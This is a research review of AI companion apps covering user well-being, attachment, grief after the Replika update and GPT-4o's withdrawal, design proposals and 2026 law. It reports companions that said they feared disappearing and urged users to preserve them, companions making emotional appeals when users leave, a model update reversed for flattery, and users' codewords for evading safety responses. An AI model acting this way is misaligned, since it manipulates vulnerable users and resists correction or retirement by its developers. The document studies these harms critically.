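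General chatbot use shows the opposite pattern. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with well-being about 0.36 higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, but only about 0.14 higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation larger than average. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. It is equally consistent with people who have few friends getting more out of chatbots.

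The survey shows that using a chatbot for companionship did not make up for a small social network. It does not show that users with small networks were worse affected than others, although Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) singled them out when it announced the study.

A weaker version of the inequality argument still holds. If chatbot companionship harmed everyone who sought it equally, isolated people would bear more of the harm because they are more likely to seek it. In the Character.AI sample, however, they were only slightly more likely to do so.

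The claim about lost social skills has less evidence to support it. The year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues found only a very weak indirect link, through less time spent with other people, and did not test social skills directly.

Intimacy with a chatbot may also be worthwhile for people who have no close relationships for it to replace. SmarterArticles cites research by Bethanie Maples and colleagues on 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty of them said, unprompted, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts do not prove that Replika was responsible, but such a benefit would go mainly to people in distress, contrary to a "rich get richer" pattern.

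### Attachment and addiction

Researchers often call a close relationship with a chatbot an attachment, and heavy use an addiction. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied the stricter psychological meanings of both words in a review of 12 studies, published in Addictive Behaviors Reports, and found that neither attachment nor addiction had been established.

Dolan explains in an article on the review that a bond, in attachment theory, has four features: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Replika users clearly turn to their companions for comfort. It is much less certain whether a companion gives anyone the confidence to try new things, and the findings about people seeing less of their friends give little reason to think so.

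Evidence on how users react to separation from a chatbot is thin as well. In the Character.AI survey, users on average agreed that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available (5.01 out of 7), but people can also be sorry to lose something without being intimate with it, such as a favourite café. Users were closer to neutral on whether they felt out of touch after a while without the chatbots (3.59). *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, an analysis based on research into human relationships, cites a stronger result from a survey of 123 Replika users, in which those with better relationships showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. That survey recruited people through social media groups for companion users, where the most devoted users are easiest to find.

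Ciriello and colleagues measured attachment style by asking people how they felt about romantic partners. Their results therefore show who becomes intimate with an AI companion, but do not establish that anyone is attached to one in the strict sense.

Reliance becomes addiction only when a person loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite real harm. Researchers often fail to separate the two. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes one definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, which makes affection part of the disorder.

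The questionnaires have similar problems. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have mostly adapted them from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or written their own. Some may not separate emotional from practical dependence, so a programmer who cannot work without a chatbot could get a similar score to someone who cannot sleep without saying goodnight to one. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a study of social anxiety and resilience, also cautions that a high dependence score does not by itself mean addiction or harm.

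The review of 12 studies has weaknesses. The records of the original search were lost, so the researchers had to recheck every included study, and they do not claim to have found all the relevant work. They also interpreted the studies individually without pooling the results. They conclude that addiction has not been shown, which does not rule it out.

Some researchers think people can become addicted to chatbots. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to "pseudosocial" companions and to endless questioning ("epistemic rabbit holes"). UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that these habits affected some people's daily lives. The research suggests that part of the attraction is how quickly and easily a chatbot grants almost any wish. Only one of the three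 types centres on a relationship, so someone could be addicted to a chatbot without feeling close to it.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* separates affection, which can make someone want to return to a conversation, from emotional dependence, which concerns how much they need it to cope with distress and whether they can still control their use. Hours of use are not enough to tell the two apart. A widower who talks to his companion for three hours every evening may have given up only television, while a student who talks for one hour may be failing a course because of it. Researchers would have to ask what each person has given up and whether they have tried to cut down and failed.

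## What happens when the company changes or withdraws a companion

Abboud and colleagues associate company control with a sense of unequal power, more vulnerability and lower well-being. Users have reason to feel exposed, since several companies have used this control to alter or withdraw companions, and many users wrote about these changes as a bereavement. But most of this evidence comes from forum posts in the weeks around a change, so it shows much less about how the mere possibility of a change affects people on an ordinary day.

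### The 2023 Replika update

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content on Replika. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*.

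Erotic role-play was a paid feature, and subscriptions cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Companions that had always taken part now replied "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Some users of the free version, which had never included the feature, also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

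On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users go back to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. The legal case continued, and Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

### Closeness and expected mourning

To gauge how much users had to lose, De Freitas and colleagues first asked 101 members of Replika forums to rate eight relationships for closeness, satisfaction and whether they could count on the other when things went wrong. On all three, Replika scored higher than a close friend and lower only than a close family member. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as feeling closer to Replika than to "even their best human friend", but participants rated "your close friend", who may not be their best friend.

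These respondents were unusual in feeling about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest they may be more reclusive than most people. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

In a second survey, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they cared about had ceased to exist. Expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users also expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or video-game character. They expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of their favourite app as by the loss of Replika, so Replika stood out for grief in particular. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's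 official channels, which probably attracted loyal users. Participants were also predicting their feelings, which people can misjudge.

### Posts before and after the update

The update was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for many people at a known time. Users did not choose when Luka would remove the feature, so their earlier mood cannot explain the timing. The update therefore provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than a single survey would.

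De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used software to classify each post's emotional tone and compared posts from before and after 3 February.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | About 25% | About 38% |
| Positive posts | About 26% | About 16% |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 0.13% (4 posts) | 0.65% (63 posts) |
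| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% (3 posts) | 3.30% (321 posts) |

The researchers also checked whether negativity normally rises at that time of year or after any update. The average daily negative share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by about 1 point over the same weeks in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023. The February update, or the news around it, therefore probably caused the rise.

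The software mislabelled some posts. Two researchers read 100 of the posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. They also found that 60 linked it to changes in the companion and 40 to losing the companion altogether, so most of the real sadness was about what Luka had done.

These are shares of posts, though, not of users. The number of posts quadrupled, and angry users probably wrote far more than satisfied ones, so the negative share could have risen even if most users hardly minded. Mentions of mental-health problems increased fivefold but still appeared in only about one post in 150.

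### The September 2026 study

The Harvard Gazette covers a newer, larger study by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles does not say whether it developed out of the 2024 paper. It examines the same Replika update, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. It also examines a second case, from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had come to like, with GPT-5.

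The researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

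These last percentages are much higher than the 0.65% in the earlier paper because they cover only posts about loss. Replika's starting figure of 13% is about half that in the earlier paper, although the figure after the update is 38% in both, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. De Freitas told the Gazette that he expects the average person to be affected too, though less strongly than Reddit users.

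### When a companion no longer seems the same

De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions by "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by deeper traits, such as morality and personality. A companion that suddenly turns cold after an update can therefore seem like a stranger, even if its name, face and chat history are unchanged.

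To test this, the researchers ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. They randomly assigned participants to versions of the update and asked how much they would mourn the original companion.

| Imagined update | Expected mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 users)** | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
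| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 |
| Companion becomes cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| **Second experiment (302 users)** | |
| No change | 13.9 |
| Companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Companion can also love hundreds of other users | 40.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion by about 12 points, but mourning was still far higher than for a companion that had not changed. If real users respond the same way, Luka's decision in March 2023 undid only part of the harm.

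In the second experiment, people agreed that both updates made the companion technically more capable, yet both increased mourning. A technical improvement can evidently still make users feel that they have lost someone. The kind of change also matters. In a further study, people thought a companion that had lost its facial expressions had changed less than one that had turned cold.

People who felt more strongly that the companion had become a different one also expected to mourn more. This fits the explanation, but participants answered both sets of questions on the same page, so the experiments cannot show that the sense of lost identity came first. The experiments used random assignment, but all the losses were imaginary. The forum posts show reactions to real losses, though without random assignment. Both support the same conclusion, so together they are more convincing than either is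 alone.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI changed or restricted GPT-4o several times before removing it from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update that had made the model too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which OpenAI restores after protests |
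| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user has chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

The first removal of GPT-4o prompted a campaign on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user could still talk to ChatGPT and call it Rui, but did not consider it the same companion on a different model.

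Some of the anger was about the company's control. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The two categories in the first comparison partly overlap, because complaining about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to it. Still, the contrast suggests that resentment of the company's control and grief for the companion are at least partly separate, which fits Abboud and colleagues' decision to treat control as its own source of harm.

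Wu followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Activity peaked around the final withdrawal. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. In 46% of the posts that made demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42% they wanted access to the model, and in only 1% they wanted compensation or other redress. These figures are provisional because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has so far checked only part of its work.

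The protesters were a small group. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270. When OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor guide to how many people had a companion on the model, since OpenAI had restored it for paying users and people without access could not choose it. Even so, most ChatGPT users probably hardly noticed the withdrawal.

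OpenAI removed GPT-4o abruptly in 2025, but gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it in 2026. It said it had built the warmth people liked into newer models, but users with companions told Semafor, in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, that the new models did not communicate in the same way. Moving to a successor is not a lasting solution, because successors are withdrawn too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

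### When the whole service closes

The Soulmate app closed a few months after the Replika update, and Banks collected written accounts from 58 Soulmate users around that time. Most experienced the closure as a complicated loss, and many called it a death, literally or as a metaphor. Some users held digital funerals.

According to Lai's summary of Banks's work, how users responded to Soulmate's closure depended partly on what they thought a companion was. Users who saw it as a personality that could exist anywhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate grieved for something they could not recover, a loss that could feel like a death.

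*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general pattern across 30 changes and closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts on Reddit rose as soon as a disruption began. The effects were generally worse when the company removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

The choice of events exaggerates how harmful changes usually are. Except where users had lost the companion completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already a record of users reacting badly to it. The results therefore leave out updates that people accepted or enjoyed, and a typical update may do no harm.

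### How users try to keep a companion

People with companions on ChatGPT often respond to a change by trying to bring the old personality back. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* describes several methods, which users learn from forums and sometimes from the companions themselves:

- **Memory documents** record the companion's character and the history of the relationship. Users keep them in ChatGPT or in outside services such as Google Docs, and prune them when they get too long.
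- **Anchor phrases** are shared expressions that a user repeats after an update to draw out the familiar personality.
- **Custom instructions** tell the model how to behave. Some people add that they know the relationship is a simulation, in the hope of avoiding safety responses.
- **Codewords** replace terms that might trigger a restriction. One participant used "glow" for "love".
- **Porting** means copying the instructions and records to another service, such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, or to a model on the user's own computer.

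These methods give users some power. In interdependence theory, being able to move a companion improves a user's alternatives and so reduces their dependence on any one company. But the copy is rarely exact. One man accepted that his companion "would be a little bit different" on a new platform, and a woman found hers "maybe a little less poetic" on Grok. Users who move a companion are still under a company's control, since the new one can change its model too.

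Saving a companion may also deepen the attachment. Some companions asked users to create memory documents or said they were afraid of disappearing, which gave users another reason to keep trying to save them. Most interview participants were still in these relationships, so the study provides little evidence of how often people try to save a companion and give up.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines about 800 Reddit posts on the end of relationships with AI. Users who thought the change was reversible often got stuck in a cycle of trying to fix it, and one described being "addicted" to the process. Those who saw the loss as final more often reflected on the relationship and moved on.

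This finding may differ from that of the experiment in which an option to go back reduced mourning because the experiment offered a reliable way back, while many forum users could only hope for one. People who accept a loss may also stop posting about it, which would make it hard to tell from a forum how many recover and how quickly.

### Reasons for changing a companion

Companies sometimes change companions because leaving them unchanged would be worse. The Italian order concerned children's access to sexual content. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, following legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some users described the ban as "absolute hell". Poonsiriwong and colleagues still consider the ban much needed, but they object to ending such relationships without helping people through it.

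OpenAI had safety reasons too. It had already reversed one GPT-4o update for excessive flattery, and it presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. On that view, the protests were a reason to go ahead with the withdrawal. But people also protest when they lose something that was good for them, so the protests can't show whether the withdrawal was right.

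Semafor reported that Abbey, a ChatGPT user who considered herself married to her companion, Lucian, was working with a therapist to cut her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. A less engaging model might help someone in her position, or it might take away her main source of comfort before she had another. Studies of posts from the weeks after a change cannot show which happens.

Some people prefer the new version. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, one survey respondent was pleased that a companion on GPT-5 was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", and another found the model less overblown. The overall tone of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the forum the study analysed, barely changed when GPT-5 arrived, but it had been gradually improving until then and gradually declined afterwards.

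A companion that never changes or ends could also do harm. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list two potentially harmful traits: "vulnerability to product sunsetting", meaning that a company can discontinue the companion, and the absence of a natural endpoint, which may leave users feeling obliged to look after a companion indefinitely. The paper proposes these harms but doesn't test them.

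### Sudden loss and everyday worry

The survey of Replika users asked people who still had a companion how they saw the relationship, so it is mainly relevant to worry about a future update rather than grief after one. The two don't always occur together. Someone can worry for years about a change that never comes, and a Replika subscriber in January 2023 might have felt secure a few weeks before the company altered her companion.

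There is some evidence that users worry day to day about a companion being changed or removed. One user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion on another app, Kindroid, and described always being wary of deletion or removal. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 22% of discussions about models in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI concerned a companion's personality drifting even though the version had not changed. Such users cannot be sure whether the company has altered something, the model is inconsistent or they are imagining it.

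In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, when the companion stayed the same, merely mentioning an option to return to the original nearly doubled expected mourning, from 8.5 to 16.2. The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden change. If so, uncertainty about what a company has done can be unsettling by itself, although the effect was small compared with that of a companion turning cold.

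Users do not necessarily think the company has the most influence over the relationship. The 43 survey respondents in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* rated the company's influence lower than their own and not detectably different from the companion's. Such views may change when the company alters or withdraws the companion. One interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* described their emotional dependence on ChatGPT in connection with the shock of losing GPT-4o in August 2025.

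Abboud and colleagues' finding implies that worrying about the company lowers well-being, but none of this evidence measures that effect. The Replika and GPT-4o cases make the finding more believable because they show that companies do change or withdraw companions. But the survey could equally have picked up the after-effects of an earlier update, especially among long-term users who remembered 2023. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare users who lived through such a change with those who joined afterward, and see whether company control was associated with lower well-being in both groups.

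## What developers and lawmakers can do

Abboud and colleagues advise app developers to add protective features that increase users' self-confidence, coping strategies, self-worth and benevolence, and to adopt "a collaborative model with consumers". Their abstract doesn't name specific features, so the concrete measures in this section are an interpretation. "Benevolence" presumably means users' kindness to others, which would fit Li's suggestion that people need to give support as well as receive it.

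The protective features would change the user. A more confident user may cope better with an update, but Luka can still alter her companion at any time. The collaborative model, which would change the company, follows more directly from the study's findings because the study associated company control with vulnerability and lower well-being. The abstract does not mention a test of either proposal.

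### Notice, older versions and export

The easiest way to share control with users is to warn them before a change. Luka gave no warning in February 2023, while OpenAI gave about two weeks before it withdrew GPT-4o in 2026. Notice lets people save their conversations or try another service, but it also gives them time to dread the change, and it can delay an urgent repair. A company could test the effect of notice by releasing an update to everyone on the same day and telling only a random half beforehand. It would need to measure well-being both during the notice period and after the update. News of the update would probably spread through forums, so the test might understate the effect.

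Some experimental evidence supports giving users access to the older version. The option to go back reduced, but did not eliminate, how much people expected to mourn a companion that had turned cold. The company would have to run two versions and fix safety faults in both. It would presumably shut down the older version one day, so the option might only postpone the loss. A trial could offer the older version to a random half of users for three months and keep surveying both groups for several months after access ended.

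An export file would contain the companion's character settings, stored memories and conversations in a format another service could read. Some people with companions on ChatGPT already compile such records by hand. The user in the earlier invented example gets an outcome of 8 from her companion and could get 3 from a rival app with no information about her. If the rival could load the companion's memories and give her 6, her dependence would fall from 5 to 2. She would gain some protection even if she never switched, because Luka would be more likely to lose her if it made the companion worse.

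If users could export their conversations, the company would lose some subscribers, and anyone who obtained an exported file could read years of intimate conversation. Researchers could test the effect by giving a random half of users an export button and asking everyone how vulnerable they feel to the company's decisions. If the theory is right, users who know about the button should feel less vulnerable even if they never press it.

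A company could let a panel of users try each update before release. It should choose the members at random, because volunteers would mostly be its most devoted users. A panel would slow down releases, and its effect is hard to test because each decision about an update applies to all users. The company could at least use a panel for every other update and compare how many users cancel after each kind.

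### Coping, other people and time limits

The case for coping features comes mainly from app reviews. Gamal Elkattan and colleagues found that help with coping was the factor most strongly associated with relief in those reviews. But someone who can calm down only with the app's help has become more dependent on it. A trial could give some users coping exercises and others ordinary conversation, then compare how well they handle stress on days without the app.

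Such features also make a company more responsible for people in crisis. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes a Harvard Business School case study of Replika. The company's internal research showed that heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental health problems. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental-health app but decided against it. Founder Eugenia Kuyda spoke of the "health and PR risks" of serving people "on the edge", though the company evidently already had such customers. State law can be another obstacle. Illinois has banned AI systems from therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

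It is difficult to design a companion that improves self-worth because the easiest way to make someone feel valued is to flatter them. A companion could instead help a user do something away from the app, such as rehearsing for a job interview, though some users would find this less pleasant than praise. Researchers could randomly assign users to a companion that praises them or one that helps them with such tasks, then ask a month later about their self-worth in general.

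The idea of prompting users to contact other people draws on the University of British Columbia trial, in which texting another student reduced loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not detectably reduce it. That trial did not test prompts, and a user with nobody to call may feel rebuffed by one. Researchers could show the prompts to a random half of users and count how often people in each group see or call others. They would need to report the results for isolated users separately, because an average could hide harm to them.

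The new study gives the least support to limits on use, since it linked constant availability to better well-being. Claypool cites the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence that greater reliance can worsen loneliness. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial does not show that a limit would help. A limit could also cut someone off at night when they most need support. A fair test would compare no limit, a fixed limit and a limit that users set themselves.

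### When the user says goodbye

Designers also control how a companion responds when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues have studied companions that respond with emotional appeals. A companion could answer "good night" with "good night", or it could ask why the user is leaving so soon. In interdependence theory, the second reply is behaviour control, because it makes leaving less comfortable than staying.

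Even if nobody deliberately writes a reply that makes users feel guilty, a model trained to prefer whatever keeps people talking may learn to produce one. Knox and colleagues list "high attachment anxiety" and a tendency to make users feel protective among the potentially harmful traits of companions, and a pleading goodbye would show both.

Claypool argues that companies have a strong incentive to maximise the time people spend with these products. He puts average daily use of Character.AI at up to 93 minutes, 18 more than TikTok. Companies that rely on subscriptions have a more mixed incentive, because pleading with users to stay might prolong a conversation but also annoy them into cancelling later.

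An experiment could randomly vary how the companion responds when users say goodbye. Longer conversations would show only that appeals to stay kept people there, so researchers should also ask users the next day whether they were glad they stayed. Removing the appeals would be a milder measure than a time limit because users could still talk for as long as they liked. Some people may enjoy a companion that says it is sorry to see them go, and an optional setting would let them keep the appeals.

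### The Stanford report

*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a September report from Stanford University's Tech Impact and Policy Center, divides responsibility among four groups. Industry should build safeguards and resist incentives to maximise engagement. Academic researchers should follow users over time and develop shared benchmarks. Civil society groups should campaign and educate the public. Policymakers should set standards for liability and age assurance (establishing how old a user is).

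The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, co-organised. Two of the organisers, Linthicum and Evan Frondorf, were from Anthropic, and participants came from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI as well as universities and civil society. The companies know their products and have data that outside researchers need, but they also have a commercial interest in the findings. This conflict of interest matters most for the partnerships between industry and academia that the report wants to strengthen. Such partnerships would be more credible if the researchers could publish unwelcome results without the company's approval.

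The report's clearest design advice is that companions should be practice for human relationships and not replace them. This supports prompts that encourage users to connect with other people, although it is still uncertain whether skills practised with a companion carry over to human relationships. The report also treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so its advice extends to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

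Participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, how much intimacy a companion should encourage, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. The report calls age checks on the device preferable to separate checks in every app, but says no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this at scale.

### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have concentrated on self-harm, disclosure and minors. The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

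| Law or action | Status | Who it protects | Limits on changing a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | In force since 5 November 2025 | All users | None |
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards minors | None |
| Italian action against Luka | Fine and compliance order in 2025 | People whose data Luka processes | None directly, though it covers data and age checks |
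| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | An inquiry, which creates no new duties | Children and teenagers | None |
| New York, Article 48 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Minors, and users whose age the company has not checked | Bans certain features, with no rule on how to withdraw them |
| California, SB 1119 | Most duties start 1 July 2027 | Minors, and everyone on services that do not check age | Child-safety assessment before a major update |

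The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, so the bill can apply to a general assistant as well as to Replika. It excludes some video game bots and bots used only for customer service.

Operators must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

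Anyone injured by a violation of this law can sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. A user whose companion began replying coldly after an update could not sue under it, because changing a companion does not violate the law.

New York has a similar law, which requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Operators must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Unlike California's three-hour reminder, New York's applies to adults as well. The attorney general enforces the law, and fines help pay for suicide prevention (WSHU, 2025).

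These notices do little about the problems described in the new study. Replika users already know they are talking to software, and their unease about the company doesn't depend on mistaking the software for a person. If people typically spend about an hour and a half a day with a companion, most will also never reach the three-hour reminder.

The Italian action is the only one of these measures aimed specifically at Replika. Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine on Luka in a statement of 19 May 2025, Garante privacy's *AI*. It found that, as of February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority considered Luka's newer age checks still deficient. It ordered the company to comply with European data protection law and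 opened a second investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

Luka's appeal was pending at the time. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's order against OpenAI, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on the alleged violations, so its judgment is little help in assessing whether the findings against Luka were sound.

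The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has asked developers what they do to limit harm to children and teenagers, according to American Action Forum's *AI Companions*. An inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it does not itself require a company to change anything. Existing consumer law may apply more broadly than the new statutes. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to Levy's (2026) Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

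### Stricter rules in 2027

New York's next law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), targets many of the emotional abilities that could make a companion seem powerful. With minors, a chatbot may not claim human emotions, imply a personal relationship, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It also may not use personal matters they disclosed in a previous session or more than 12 hours earlier. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

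The bans also apply to any user whose age the operator has not checked, and declaring one's age does not count as a check. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either requires no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. A New York Replika user who refuses every method would have a companion that can't recall the personal things she told it the day before or say that it loves her. For her, the change could feel much like the 2023 update, and the law does not require the company to warn her. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, only about nine weeks before it takes effect.

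California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, with some exceptions from age 16. A companion may not express romantic interest in a child, discourage breaks or present a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship.

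Lecher writes that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but under the text, an operator facing a credible and imminent threat can instead connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

The law removes SB 243's special duties towards minors, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July 2027. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, and this one sets no later date for the removal. The old duties therefore appear to end six months before most of the new ones begin.

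SB 1119 comes closest to regulating updates. Before releasing a companion or materially changing one, an operator must assess the risks to children and document how it reduces them. These risks include severe and foreseeable emotional harm, which might cover a child's distress at losing a familiar companion, although the law does not mention that case. Operators that allow children must also have independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing products. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Luka is probably below that limit, since Sensor Tower estimated that all companion apps together made about $150 million in one quarter.

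If Luka keeps children off Replika, its main duty will be to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. An operator that does not check ages must apply the child protections, including the time limits, to everyone.

None of these four state laws requires a company to notify users of a change, keep an older version or let users export a companion. A legislature could add those requirements without deciding how intimate a companion should be.

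### Objections to regulation

Some rules would remove what users value. Memory and affection are central to many people's relationships with Replika, and there is limited evidence that either causes lasting harm. The review that Dolan describes also found no proof of addiction, which weakens the case for treating every devoted user as a patient.

Adults may also choose such relationships knowingly. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a 44-year-old woman called Vera describes her romance with a customised version of Claude. She had started using AI for small tasks such as calculating the calories in her dogs' food, and said of the relationship that "it just kind of happened". Because she did not set out to find a companion, it is harder to say that she made an informed choice at the beginning. But people drift into human relationships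 too, and Vera has still chosen to continue hers.

Robert Mahari of Stanford, by contrast, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable, and worries that lawmakers will rely on age checks and neglect adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two concerns. It recommends protecting all users from extreme harms while leaving them options that suit their preferences, and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

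The objection that adults should be free to choose applies to bans and compulsory time limits. It is much weaker against requirements for notice and export, which give adults more choice. It applies partly to a ban on companions pleading with users who say goodbye, because that would change the companion's behaviour without restricting how long anyone could talk to it.

A duty to preserve old versions is harder to defend, because the old version may be dangerous. OpenAI reversed one GPT-4o update because it made the model too flattering, and the Italian authority's 2023 order against Luka over risks to children took effect immediately. A law could allow exceptions for safety, but a company might then describe any unpopular change as a safety measure. Requiring the company to give its reasons to a regulator would make that harder, but would add some delay and paperwork.

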